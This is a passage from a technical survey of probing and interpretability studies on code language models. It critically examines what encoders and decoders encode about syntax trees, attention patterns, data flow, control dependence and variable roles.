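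Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado also varied the size of the subspace from 8 to 512 dimensions. Scores peaked between 64 and 128, and they conclude that the models store syntax in 8% to 17% of their dimensions. That conclusion is too strong, because $B$ can't shrink unhelpful directions. A larger subspace therefore adds irrelevant information to every distance, and at 768 dimensions $B$ would only rotate the hidden state. The peak is this probe's best compromise between capturing syntax and excluding irrelevant information, so some syntactic information may well lie outside a subspace of that size.

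In *CoHalLo*, Jia, Sang and colleagues (2025) later adapted the method to find mistakes in AI-written code. They fine-tuned four small models, including CodeBERT and CodeT5, to recognise faulty code. They rebuilt a tree from the hidden states and used its differences from the real tree to rank suspicious lines. The top-ranked line was faulty 43% of the time. They assume that the rebuilt tree contains the syntax that influenced the model's prediction. But the original probe missed about a quarter of Python nodes even in ordinary pretrained models, so some of the differences probably show only which nodes are hard to recover.

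### An English model on code tasks

RoBERTa's result was not the first of its kind. Karmakar and Robbes (2021), in *What do pre-trained code models know about code?*, trained linear probes on four Java tasks, using BERT, an English model, as the baseline:

| Task | Chance | BERT | CodeBERT | CodeBERTa | GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax-tree label of a token (20 labels) | 5 | 89.90 | 89.45 | 92.55 | 85.50 |
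| Cyclomatic complexity (0 to 9) | 10 | 42.65 | 41.40 | 40.80 | 46.70 |
| Code length (5 ranges) | 20 | 76.05 | 68.15 | 70.35 | 71.10 |
| Misspelled type, such as `flaot` | 50 | 86.85 | 93.85 | 90.10 | 97.20 |

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, which grows with each branch or loop. BERT came first on length and second on tree labels and complexity. Karmakar and Robbes suspected that BERT had learned little about code, and that the code models had encoded these properties less well than expected.

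The tasks are another likely reason. A token's label in the tree can often be predicted from the token alone, and the study had no baseline to show how accurate a probe could be using only token identity. The model rankings also differ from those in AST-Probe. CodeBERTa was the best model at labelling single tokens and GraphCodeBERT the worst, whereas on AST-Probe's Python trees GraphCodeBERT came first and CodeBERTa came last among the pretrained models. The programming languages differed, but labelling a token and working out how tokens nest are evidently different skills.

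The misspelling task is meant to test semantics, but a model can notice that `flaot` is misspelled without knowing what a type is. Still, the results show that training on code makes the information needed for the task much easier to extract. A probe on GraphCodeBERT did better with 100 training examples than a probe on BERT did with 10,000.

*INSPECT* (Karmakar and Robbes, 2023) extended this probing to fifteen Java tasks and eight code models: CodeBERT, CodeBERTa, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5, JavaBERT, PLBART, UniXcoder and CodeReviewer. Each task had 10,000 examples, balanced across its labels. The probe's input was usually a single vector summarizing the whole Java method.

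| What the probe predicts | Chance | BERT | Best code model | Best layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category of a keyword, operator or symbol | 10 | 54.0 | 79.2 | early |
| Kind of identifier: package, class, method or variable | 25 | 67.8 | 79.5 | middle |
| Code length | 20 | 81.3 | 88.5 | early |
| Has a type name been misspelled? | 50 | 89.9 | 95.9 | early |
| Has an assignment operator replaced a comparison? | 50 | 65.3 | 83.5 | early to middle |
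| Have two neighbouring tokens changed places? | 50 | 51.4 | 71.2 | late |
| Has another identifier replaced one? | 50 | 54.6 | 71.0 | late |
| Has a random keyword replaced one? | 50 | 62.4 | 64.3 | middle |
| Has a similar keyword replaced one? | 50 | 61.5 | 65.0 | late |
| Number of different operators | 10 | 20.4 | 24.0 | middle |
| Number of different variables | 10 | 22.5 | 33.7 | middle |
| Number of blocks such as `if`, `for` and `try` | 10 | 31.8 | 39.5 | early to middle |
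| Deepest level of indentation | 20 | 59.5 | 64.7 | middle |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 10 | 34.6 | 39.5 | early to middle |
| Number of possible execution paths | 10 | 29.0 | 35.4 | early to middle |

The swapped-token task is the most convincing syntax test of the fifteen. Swapping two tokens turns `int foo = 4` into `int = foo 4`, so only the word order is wrong. BERT barely beats random guessing (50%). CodeBERT reaches 71.2% and GraphCodeBERT 69.4%, but none of the other six code models exceeds 55%. These two may do well mainly because CodeBERT was pretrained on a similar task, replaced token detection, and GraphCodeBERT was initialized from CodeBERT's weights.

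The keyword task tests the probe on keywords it wasn't trained on, so it can't succeed by memorising each word's category. For example, it might train on `int` and `double` and be tested on `float` and `short`. Code models outperform BERT by the most on this task, by up to 25 points.

On indentation, cyclomatic complexity and random keyword replacement, by contrast, only two of the eight code models beat BERT. Karmakar and Robbes attribute BERT's good results on structural tasks to the code models' poor performance. Their explanation is fair, since even the best model got cyclomatic complexity right only 39.5% of the time. Code models were much better at recognising that a method lacked a feature than at counting how many times the feature occurred.

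But these tasks also demand less knowledge of syntax than their names suggest. A probe can estimate complexity fairly well by counting words such as `if`, `for` and `while`, which are all English words. Karmakar and Robbes removed tabs and line breaks before probing, so the "indentation" task mostly measures how deeply the braces nest. BERT's pretraining also included judging whether two sentences belonged together, which trained its summary vector directly, while CodeBERTa, for example, dropped that objective. A probe on the summary vector could therefore favour BERT even if the code models' individual token vectors contained more structure.

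### Which layers hold the syntax?

AST-Probe did best in the middle layers of the 12-layer models. INSPECT's results partly match this. Its probes predict the number of blocks and variables best somewhere between the early and middle layers, but they predict keyword categories best at layer 1 and detect swapped tokens best in late layers. Karmakar and Robbes left decoders out of INSPECT because the ones they tried scored poorly, and they suggest that decoders may be harder to probe.

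AST-Probe would also need changes to work on a decoder. In `sum_list`, the height of 11 between `0` and `for` depends on the size of the loop that follows, which a decoder hasn't processed when it reaches `for`. Depth measured from the top of the tree would be a fairer target, since it depends mostly on earlier code.

Yin and colleagues ran a simpler test on their two decoders, using a linear probe to predict each token's node type. Accuracy started high in the earliest layers, fell to a low point near layer 9 in the Llama model and near layer 36 in the larger Qwen model, and rose again towards the end. This looks like the opposite of AST-Probe's result, but both can be right because the tasks require different information. Accuracy on node types probably starts high because the early layers still closely resemble the input tokens, and a token such as `for` already indicates its node type.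 Karmakar and Robbes's keyword task also peaks early. Rebuilding a tree requires information about how tokens nest as well, and CodeBERT's raw token vectors score only 0.36 at that. Neither result shows where syntax as a whole is located.

Clustering token vectors avoids having to choose a classifier. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (Sharma, Pungliya et al., 2025) divided them into 350 clusters and called a cluster aligned if at least 90% of its tokens had the same syntactic label. In CodeBERT, 328 clusters were aligned. Alignment was highest in the early and middle layers of CodeBERT, UniXcoder and the decoder DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, then levelled off or fell in later layers.

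The count of 328 is less impressive than it sounds. Sharma and colleagues had discarded very frequent tokens such as `int`, `{` and `;` to keep them from dominating the clusters. Many of the remaining tokens were presumably identifiers, and a cluster containing only identifiers easily counts as aligned. The aligned clusters covered only half of the syntactic labels. *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (2024) also found that hidden states cluster by token type rather than by syntactic relation.

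### Neurons for loops and imports

Some recent studies look for individual neurons that respond to a construct. In the first two studies below, a neuron is one number in the output of a layer's feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. *CSP-Atlas* (Wilam, 2026) compared code that contains a construct with code that contains only its keyword, such as a real `break` statement and the string `"for break results"`. A neuron that responds only to the real statement must be detecting more than the word.

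In a small, sparse 8-layer Python model, almost none of a construct's active neurons were such neurons at layer 1, counting from 0. At layer 5, the share was 30% for six one-line statements such as `import` and `break`. For constructs such as `for` and `if`, it peaked at about 10%. A stricter activation threshold raised the figure for the one-line statements to 62.5%, but that is 10 of 16 neurons, summed over all six statements.

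In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) then applied the method to two larger decoders and two languages, Python and Rust. The share of construct-specific neurons peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B but at layers 6 and 7 in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Ranking the constructs by their share of neurons gave moderately similar results in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. If these measurements are sound, the layers where a decoder encodes syntax vary by model, so a layer chosen from one model is a poor guide to another.

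There is some reason to doubt these lists of neurons, because every neuron had to pass the same fixed threshold even though neurons differ greatly in how active they normally are. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, instead measures each neuron's response relative to its usual variation on ordinary code. In OpenCoder-1.5B, coarser versions of this baseline picked out different neurons. Changing the mix of surrounding code also shifted a construct's profile by a median of 2.34 times the difference between two random sets of prompts. A list of "for-loop neurons" therefore depends quite heavily on how the researcher builds the test.

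Yin and colleagues have the clearest evidence that some of the neurons they found affect the model's output. They switched off 4,656 neurons that they had identified as specific to Python, 0.34% of those in Llama-3.1-8B. The share of Python problems the model solved within three attempts fell from 46% to 8%, while switching off an equal number of random neurons reduced it only to 38%. But the share for JavaScript also fell, from 41% to 9%, so the neurons aren't exclusive to Python. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) had similar trouble separating closely related languages, and could not isolate neurons for Java or C# in Llama 3.1. These experiments concern whole languages, so they don't show whether any of the neurons help to track a syntax tree.

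The 2025 and 2026 studies of larger models support the broad claim that training produces syntactic information beyond the keywords, but they don't confirm that this information generally peaks in the middle layers. None of them rebuilds a whole tree from a large decoder, so AST-Probe's scores still cover only small models from 2022 or earlier.

### What brackets and keywords give away

Syntax is easy to probe for because programs mark it explicitly. Braces show where a block ends in Java, and indentation does so in Python. In the body of `sum_list`, the two largest values of $d$ come immediately before `for` and `return`. A probe that had learned only that these words start statements could find both main cuts.

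AST-Probe's baselines address only part of this problem. Raw token vectors identify the keywords on either side of a gap, but not how many brackets are still open. A more demanding baseline would build the best tree it could from only the brackets, indentation and keywords. We don't know how far above that baseline a score of 0.75 would be. But the probe is linear, so the models may encode more of the tree than that score suggests.

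The probe may also rely on names, because it was trained and tested on code with its original identifiers. A version of the Jabberwocky test would check this by measuring F1 on functions with renamed identifiers. Any drop would be due to the new names, which could affect either the probe or the hidden states.

Even a perfect score would not show that a model encodes data flow, because the model could encode every node of the tree without encoding where the returned `total` gets its value.

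## Does attention follow the syntax tree and the data flow?

Researchers can look for program structure in attention without training a probe. Every attention head assigns a weight to each pair of tokens, so they can check whether the syntax tree or the data flow connects the heavily weighted pairs. Two studies of CodeBERT and similar models did this and reached opposite conclusions, although their measurements conflict much less. Wan, Sui and colleagues (2022), in *What Do They Capture?*, concluded that attention aligns strongly with syntax. Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, concluded that attention misses most of the relations in a program, and that larger models encode fewer of them than small ones.

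### From attention weights to a graph

Both groups treat tokens as the nodes of a graph, draw an edge wherever a head's attention weight exceeds a threshold, and compare these edges with the program's real relations. Two tokens count as syntactically related if they have the same parent in the syntax tree. On line 3 of `sum_list`, `for v in values:`, all five tokens are children of the loop node, so each is related to the other four.

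Here are some invented weights for one head. They show how much three of those tokens attend to the rest of the line and to the first `total` on line 4:

| Attention from | `for` | `v` | `in` | `values` | `:` | `total` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `for` | – | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| `in` | 0.15 | 0.04 | – | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| `values` | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.08 | – | 0.50 | 0.10 |

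The rest of each row's weight goes to other tokens, none of which gets more than 0.05. The three rows contain 12 related pairs, four per row. Precision, recall and the F-score work as they did for AST-Probe, but they now count edges instead of tree nodes:

| Threshold | Edges drawn | Correct | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

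At a threshold of 0.3, all three of the head's edges match related pairs in the syntax tree, but each edge only connects a token to the next one. Lowering the threshold adds five correct edges and two wrong ones. Four related pairs are still missing, three of which connect a keyword with an identifier. The data-flow version works the same way, with the links between variables as the related pairs.

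### Why the two studies disagree

Wan and colleagues analyzed 5,000 functions, counting attention weights above 0.3 as strong. They reported only precision, the share of strongly weighted token pairs that had the same parent in the syntax tree. It was 67.25% for CodeBERT's best head and 59% for GraphCodeBERT's. Both heads were in the last two layers.

Anand and colleagues examined 3,000 Python functions and also measured recall, which was very low at a threshold of 0.3. Most heads had their highest F-score at 0.05, so they used that threshold and picked the head with the best F-score in each layer. These heads typically recovered 30–40% of the syntactic relations and around 50% of the data-flow relations. In encoder-only models, the share of relations recovered fell in the deeper layers, where Wan and colleagues had found the best alignment. Both results can be true, because most of a head's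 strong links can be syntactic even if it misses most of the syntactic relations.

Anand and colleagues also object that a threshold of 0.3 discards more than 99.5% of attention values, but most of this loss is unavoidable. A token's attention weights sum to one, so at most three of them can exceed 0.3. In a 200-token function, that is at most 600 of 40,000 values, so at least 98.5% must fall below the threshold whatever the model has learned. Even their own threshold of 0.05 discards 98.4% of CodeBERT's values. The low recall is a better objection, though the threshold is partly responsible for that too. Each token in `for v in values:` has four siblings, so no head can give all four a weight above 0.3.

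Their other objection is that the most precise heads often just attend to the next token, as in the example. But this doesn't seem to apply to Wan and colleagues' score. In a footnote, they exclude neighbouring tokens from the related pairs, so the example head would score 0 at a threshold of 0.3. They also checked how much each head's attention changed from one program to another, and classed their best head as responding to content rather than position.

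The 67.25% has no baseline, which matters because tokens that are close together often share a parent anyway. Wan and colleagues did use baselines in another experiment, which needed no threshold. They measured how much the attention patterns of neighbouring tokens differed, then built a tree by repeatedly splitting the token sequence, as AST-Probe does. CodeBERT's trees had an F1 of 45 and GraphCodeBERT's 51, compared with 26 for a tree that always branches to the right. These are the best results from many layers, heads and distance measures, so they are probably somewhat optimistic. The gap is still large, and I would put more weight on it than on the precision of a single head.

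### Links between keywords and identifiers

Anand and colleagues argue that attention doesn't encode the links between identifiers and syntactic tokens, such as keywords, operators and brackets. In their example, the keyword `if` attends to `is` but not to the variable being tested. To measure this, they counted how many edges they would have to add or delete to turn an attention head's graph into the syntax graph. The full syntax graph required 1.5 to 2 times as many changes per token as a version without identifiers.

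That inference is too strong. Let $X$ be the set of extra edges in the full graph and $M$ the set of edges in the head's graph. If each token stays matched to itself, including $X$ changes the cost by

$$|X| - 2\,|M \cap X|$$

The cost therefore rises whenever the head has fewer than half of the extra edges. It would rise even for a head that recovered 40% of every kind of relation and so treated identifiers no worse than keywords. Measuring recall separately for each kind of pair would be a more direct test.

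When the tokenizer had split a name into pieces, they averaged the weights of the pieces, which may also have lowered the scores. If a head gives 0.04 to each of three pieces of `sum_list`, the name receives 0.12 in total, but the average is 0.04 and the edge disappears. This can't be the whole explanation, because links between two identifiers are affected by the same averaging and still scored better.

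Separate evidence suggests that attention heads pick out keywords more easily than names. *Benchmarking Language Models for Code Syntax Understanding* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used no threshold. It tested whether a head's most heavily weighted token was the right one, and chose the best head for each of 43 syntactic relations in Python. In CuBERT, another small code model, the best head found the `else` belonging to an `if` 92.7% of the time. The best head for finding the value assigned to a target was right only 39.8% of the time, compared with 71.2% for always picking the token two places to the right.

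Even with a different attention head allowed for each relation, CodeBERT averaged 33.1 over all relations and GraphCodeBERT 39.3, while a simple rule that picks a fixed offset for each relation scored 43.6. On English, BERT scored 64.6 and the fixed-offset rule 47.1. The code models' lower scores than the fixed-offset rule are the most serious evidence against the claim that attention follows program syntax.

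But many of the errors were near misses. Shen and colleagues inspected 50 cases in which CuBERT's head missed the first argument of a Python function call, and in 45 of them it had selected a parenthesis. When they counted any token inside the right part of the program as correct, CuBERT scored 64.3 and the fixed-offset rule 63.6.

### Does a missing edge mean missing knowledge?

A single head's attention map is a poor guide to what the whole model encodes, partly because different heads can capture different relations. Anand and colleagues' figure of 30–40% describes one head per layer, so it may exclude relations that other heads capture. *What does Transformer learn about source code?* (2022) instead combined attention scores into a single graph and extracted many syntactic and data-flow edges from it, including links from a variable to its last read and last write.

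Information can also travel through intermediate tokens. The `total` on line 5 of `sum_list` might attend to the `total` on line 4, which attended to line 2 in an earlier layer. Line 5 then has access to information from line 2 without attending to it directly.

Even a large attention weight between two tokens can have almost no effect, because it multiplies a vector from the other token that may be close to zero. Saad and Sharma (2023), in *Naturalness of Attention*, found that CodeBERT's markers for the start and end of the input get high weights but contribute little. When they scored the size of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone, the best head's agreement with the syntax tree in layer 2 rose from 54.8% to 83.4%. Weights alone did slightly better in a few layers. The 83.4% may include a lot of next-token attention, because their definition of a related pair doesn't exclude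 adjacent tokens.

The hidden states give a more direct answer. Wan and colleagues trained a structural probe to predict distances between tokens in the syntax tree. Its rank correlation with the true distances was 0.85 at CodeBERT's layer 5, up from 0.60 with the token vectors alone. Anand and colleagues used DirectProbe, the clustering method, on pairs of tokens. It had to predict whether a keyword and an identifier share a parent, how far apart they are in the tree (2 to 6 steps), and whether a data-flow edge links two identifiers. This table averages their last-layer accuracies over the labels of each task:

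| Model | Same parent | Tree distance | Data flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 20% | 33% |
| CodeBERT | 83% | 62% | 83% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 81% | 61% | 86% |
| CodeT5+, 220 million parameters | 84% | 67% | 82% |
| CodeT5+, 770 million | 81% | 63% | 81% |
| CodeT5+, 2 billion, decoder | 70% | 51% | 72% |
| CodeGen, 3.7 billion | 80% | 61% | 80% |

In the clearest case, CodeGen's attention shows almost no code relations in the deeper layers, but its last hidden states predict all three properties about as well as CodeBERT's. A missing attention edge is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

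The tree-distance accuracies are three times what guessing would give, so the models seem partly able to tell different syntactic structures apart, although Anand and colleagues conclude that they can't. They also conclude that the models encode these relations non-linearly, because DirectProbe usually needed more clusters than there were labels. For data flow in CodeBERT, it needed four clusters for three labels, but one of those clusters contained only one of the 3,600 pairs.

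The data-flow scores may overstate what the models know. A link from a variable's use to the place that set its value normally joins two tokens with the same name, so comparing names is enough to find many of these links. CodeGen's errors fit this explanation, since its accuracy was 86% and 92% on the two kinds of data-flow link but only 63% on pairs with no link. Testing pairs that share a name but have no data-flow link would show how much of the score comes from names.

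Relations can appear even in the hidden states of a model without attention. *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three tasks to compare CodeSSM, which mixes information between tokens using learned filters, with RoCoder, an attention-based encoder of similar size trained on the same amount of data. After pretraining, CodeSSM captured syntax better than RoCoder, and in the deeper layers it also captured data flow better.

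### Do larger and fine-tuned models encode less?

The table gives little support to the claim that larger models encode much less. CodeGen, the largest model in it, stays within about three points of CodeBERT. The 2-billion-parameter decoder scores much lower in its last layer, but its middle layer reaches 81% on the same-parent task. Anand and colleagues' main results for this model come from its encoder, which follows the design of a 350-million-parameter model, so they are weak evidence about the effect of size.

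Size is also mixed up with architecture, because the networks above a billion parameters in the study are decoders. Anand and colleagues point out that `if` and `var1` are two steps apart in `if var1:` but three steps apart in `if var1 == var2:`. An encoder can use the `==` to tell these cases apart, but a decoder processes `var1` before the `==`, so it can only predict which case applies. A fair test of size would compare small and large decoders from the same family, on relations that the earlier code determines.

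A fixed threshold may also miss more real links in large decoders. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) classified what all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attend to in novels. It excluded attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of weight regardless of the text's content. Almost every head spread its remaining weight over several kinds of operation, and the median head put less than a quarter of that weight on its main operation. If heads behave similarly on code, many real links could fall below 0.05.

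Fine-tuning has a clearer effect, which depends on the task. Anand and colleagues found that training CodeT5 to summarise code lowered its last-layer accuracy from 83% to 71% on the same-parent task and from 78% to 73% on data flow. CodeRL, which learned to generate code with feedback from test cases, was only two to four points below the model it started from. Wu and colleagues found that training for type inference made RoCoder better at short-range syntax and CodeSSM worse, while training CodeSSM to match questions with answers did little harm. A fine-tuned model may lose structure that the new task doesn't require, though not always.

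*Less Is More* (2026) still cites the original claim in its strong form to argue that generating code-analysis queries from plain English is fragile at any model scale, but the evidence covers only models up to 3.7 billion parameters. More recent studies of attention have mixed results. *Adaptive Critical Token-Aware Retrieval for Repository-Level Code Generation* (2026) reports that code models attend heavily to delimiters and operators, and that larger models are better at focusing on essential tokens. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) examined how Pythia-1.4B, a general language model, processed chains such as `a = 42; b = a;` at different stages of training. Heads that attend to the previous link in the chain formed later and more weakly for code than for similar chains in English, which the paper attributes partly to the small amount of code in the training data.

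Neither of these studies repeats the graph comparison on a large code model. The most detailed study of syntax in such a model is *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (Miller, Rai and Yao, 2025). It gave the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama 168 unfinished lines such as `print(str(1` and examined how the model predicted the number of closing parentheses. Two heads, in layers 27 and 30, had much the same attention maps. Both attended mainly to the right place, the innermost call that was still open. But only the layer-30 head raised the score of the correct token whether the line needed two, three or four parentheses. The layer-27 head always raised the score for two, which helped on lines that needed two and pushed the model towards a syntax error on the others.

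## Do models encode data flow, control flow and the role of each variable?

Name matching may account for part of Anand and colleagues' data-flow scores. Other studies have tested harder properties: whether one statement controls another, whether a variable is in scope, and what role a variable has in its function. For most of these, a probe on a pretrained model beats simple baselines, but often by much less than the raw score suggests. There is little evidence so far that large models use this information when they write code.

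### Links between statements

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Code Pre-trained Models Powerful to Learn Code Syntax and Semantics?*, probed for three kinds of link between whole statements. A data dependence is data flow between statements, a control-flow edge joins statements that can run one right after the other, and a control dependence means that one statement decides whether another runs. These are the links among the four lines in the body of `sum_list`:

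| Lines | Data dependence | Control dependence | Control flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | no | no | yes |
| 2 and 4 | yes, through `total` | no | no |
| 2 and 5 | yes, through `total` | no | no |
| 3 and 4 | yes, through `v` | yes | yes |
| 3 and 5 | no | no | yes |
| 4 and 5 | yes, through `total` | no | no |

For each pair of statements, the probe receives the frozen hidden states of all their tokens. A small trained attention layer condenses each statement into one vector, and a small neural network predicts from the two vectors whether the link exists. Another test covers longer-range connections. It checks whether two statements belong to the same dependence graph, even if no edge joins them directly. Two syntax tests cover whether two tokens belong to the same statement and what grammatical role each token has.

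The 2024 version of the study applied these four tests to seven models: CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, UniXcoder, CodeT5, and the larger CodeT5+, Code Llama and StarCoder. The programs were in Java and C/C++. The main score was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

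Here $TP$ and $TN$ count the linked and unlinked pairs that the probe got right, and $FP$ and $FN$ count its false alarms and misses. If half the pairs are linked and both kinds of mistake are equally common, an MCC of 0.6 corresponds to 80% accuracy.

CodeBERT's MCC passed 0.6 on both data and control dependence. CodeT5 did best on both dependence tasks, particularly in its last few layers, while GraphCodeBERT was slightly ahead on control flow. UniXcoder did worst, especially after layer 7. The three larger models had no clear advantage over the small ones. The larger models did best in their shallow layers, and StarCoder's scores fell sharply in its deep layers.

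Across the models, control dependence was the easiest link to predict and control flow the hardest. On the longer-range test, however, data dependence was easier than control dependence. Ma and colleagues connect the weak control-flow scores to the trouble language models have with tasks about running code. That may be right, but the scores for different graphs aren't strictly comparable, because each graph has its own set of linked and unlinked pairs.

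Much of the score on dependence edges doesn't require pretraining. An earlier version of the study compared CodeBERT with a copy that had random weights. Pretraining raised the MCC for syntax-tree links by 10 to 20 points in most layers, but usually by less than 10 points for dependence links. If scores in the two versions of the study are comparable, a probe on the untrained network would reach an MCC of about 0.5 or more on dependence links. A likely reason, given by Ma and colleagues, is that `a=b*2` and `c=a+10` share the name `a`. In the table above, a probe that only compared names would get every entry in the data-dependence column right. For control dependence, a probe can learn that one of the two statements has to begin with a word such as `if` or `for`.

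They also counted the attention heads that give significantly more weight to linked tokens than to others. For data dependence in Java, 133 of CodeBERT's 144 heads did, compared with 135 of GraphCodeBERT's, so GraphCodeBERT's extra training on data flow barely changed the count. With over 10,000 inputs, even a tiny difference in weight is statistically significant, so it is hard to learn much from these counts.

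None of the 1,920 heads in StarCoder, a decoder, passed the test for control dependence. If attention were unrelated to control dependence, about 19 would have passed by chance at the 1% threshold. Attention weights must therefore have been systematically lower on tokens linked by control dependence than on others. One possible cause is the decoder's mask, which stops tokens from attending to later ones, so an `if` can't attend to the statements it controls.

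### Scope, names and correct programs

Troshin and Chirkova (2022), in *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*, used linear probes on a wider range of properties. This table gives the percentage of wrong predictions for two encoder-decoder models, PLBART and CodeT5, at the best layer:

| What the probe predicts | PLBART encoder | CodeT5 encoder | CodeT5 decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A token's path from the root of the syntax tree (15 common paths) | 1.1 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
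| Is this variable in scope? | 4.2 | 1.4 | 6.1 |
| Has another variable's name replaced the right one? | 8.0 | 4.6 | 17.6 |
| Data-flow edge between two tokens | 16.7 | 16.1 | 23.0 |
| A variable's hidden name (15 common names) | 18.6 | 16.2 | 21.1 |
| Did a contest accept this program? | 23.9 | 22.8 | 26.8 |
| Do programmers find the code readable? | 22.6 | 24.7 | 24.6 |

The scope test is the most informative about program structure. Troshin and Chirkova inserted a statement printing a variable at a random point after its declaration. If the program declares `y` inside an `if` block, printing `y` is valid inside the block and an error after it. Both versions contain the same names, so the model can't distinguish them by matching names and has to track where the block ends. When Troshin and Chirkova masked different parts of the code, masking punctuation hurt performance most on almost every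 task, as one would expect if the models track blocks through braces.

The data-flow result has an unusual limitation. The probe receives the hidden states of the two tokens side by side, so its preference for "edge" over "no edge" is a sum of one term for each token:

$$s(i,j) = a \cdot h_i + b \cdot h_j + c$$

No part of this formula compares the tokens with each other. In `sum_list`, one edge runs from `total` on line 2 to the `total` being read on line 4, and another from `v` on line 3 to `v` on line 4. No edge runs from `total` on line 2 to `v` on line 4, or from `v` on line 3 to the `total` being read on line 4. Whatever weights the probe learns, the scores of the two real edges have the same sum as the scores of the other two pairs, so the probe must get at least one of the four wrong.

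The probe's 84% accuracy on CodeT5 must come from information in each token's hidden state taken separately, such as whether the token is the target of an assignment. A three-layer probe, which can compare the tokens, did significantly better on data flow and about the same on most other tasks. But such a probe can also match the variable names itself. Replacing the names with `var1`, `var2` and so on had little effect except on the naming task, but this doesn't rule out name matching, because each variable keeps the same placeholder throughout.

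The contest task was meant to require an understanding of what a program does. Models predict whether the contest accepted each of 934 Python solutions to one problem, which requires checking whether every character in a string has an equal neighbour. The contest accepted 550 solutions, so always predicting "accepted" would be wrong 41% of the time. CodeT5's encoder reduced the error rate to 23%, but a classifier that only counted the words in each program did almost as well. Troshin and Chirkova conclude that the models lack a deeper understanding of semantics.

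The test is too weak to support that conclusion, because the poor results may reflect the probe as much as the models. The probe's input was the average of all the token vectors in a program, so one wrong comparison sign among hundreds of correct tokens could easily have little effect on it. The probe also had only about 700 training programs, fewer than the 768 numbers in a CodeBERT vector.

Code-specific training objectives helped mainly on the properties they targeted. GraphCodeBERT, which was trained to predict data-flow edges, did best on data flow, and CodeT5 and GraphCodeBERT did best on the scope and wrong-variable tests. Model size mattered less. CodeT5's data-flow error was 16.2% with 60 million parameters and 16.1% with 220 million.

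When Troshin and Chirkova fine-tuned PLBART on five tasks and probed it again, the effect depended on the task. Translating Python into Java preserved almost all the information the probes had detected, while generating or summarising code usually lost slightly more. Clone detection and defect prediction, which require only a yes-or-no answer, caused the largest losses. Troshin and Chirkova suggest that models trained on these two tasks may rely on spurious features instead of syntax or semantics. PLBART models trained on the same tasks from random weights usually did much worse on the probes, so most of the information had come from pretraining.

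### Following a value from one line to another

Distance doesn't seem to make data flow much harder to predict. Wu and colleagues found that CodeSSM still encoded data-flow edges well in programs of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, although its pretraining inputs had a length of 256. On these long programs, its deeper layers encoded local syntax less well. However, identical variable names can be matched at any distance, so name matching could explain this result, as it could the other data-flow scores.

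Changing a model's hidden states gives more direct evidence. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) did this with activation patching on a transformer that reads a series of assignments and then reports the value of one variable. Patches affected the answer at the right-hand sides of the relevant assignments, and then at the variable in the final query and the colon after it. The path through the assignments changed with the program, as it should if the model follows the links between them. This shows a transformer using data flow, though in a far simpler setting than ordinary code.

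Name matching may even be part of how a model follows data flow. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a small circuit that tracks whether a variable called `current` holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the name `current` onto the token `set()` or `""`. To recover the type later, a second head uses the name to find that token. This lookup works when the program assigns the variable only once, but it isn't enough when a later line may have replaced the value. Probing studies would be more informative if they concentrated on such cases.

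### What each variable is for

Testing for variable roles checks whether models encode more than which variables share a name. Both `i = i + 3` and `total = total + v` add to a variable inside a loop, but `i` takes predictable values, while `total` accumulates data. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues used eleven roles that Jorma Sajaniemi defined for studying how people understand programs.

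They wrote rules for each role and applied them to a graph of each program's syntax, control flow and data dependences, without running any code. To count as a "gatherer", their term for an accumulator like `total`, a variable must be updated in a loop from its own value and data that isn't predictable from the start. Across 126,926 files in C, C++, JavaScript, Python and Ruby, the rules gave at least one role to 1.74 million of the 3.5 million variables. About three quarters of the labels were "fixed value".

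To check the rules, a person labelled 660 variables without seeing the automatic labels. In this table, precision is the percentage of the rules' labels that the person agreed with, and recall is the percentage of the person's labels that the rules found:

| Role | What the variable does | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | keeps its first value | 83 | 61 |
| Stepper | moves through predictable values | 96 | 58 |
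| Walker | moves through a data structure | 100 | 79 |
| Follower | tracks another changing variable | 90 | 82 |
| Gatherer | accumulates individual values | 90 | 72 |
| Most-recent holder | holds the latest value | 67 | 47 |
| Most-wanted holder | holds the best value so far | 90 | 100 |
| One-way flag | has two values and changes at most once | 100 | 81 |
| Container | stores elements that come and go | 73 | 81 |
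| Organizer | only reorders its elements | 85 | 89 |
| Temporary | holds data briefly | 83 | 59 |

The sample deliberately included difficult cases, such as variables called `best` that the rules hadn't labelled as most-wanted holders, so recall on ordinary code may be higher. Still, in the experiments below, some variables labelled as lacking a role probably have it.

A variable's role depends on how the program is written, so it can change even when the program's behaviour doesn't. In `sum_list`, `v` is a walker because the `for` loop assigns it each element in turn. In the `while` version, `i` is a stepper that advances through the list, and `v` arguably becomes a most-recent holder.

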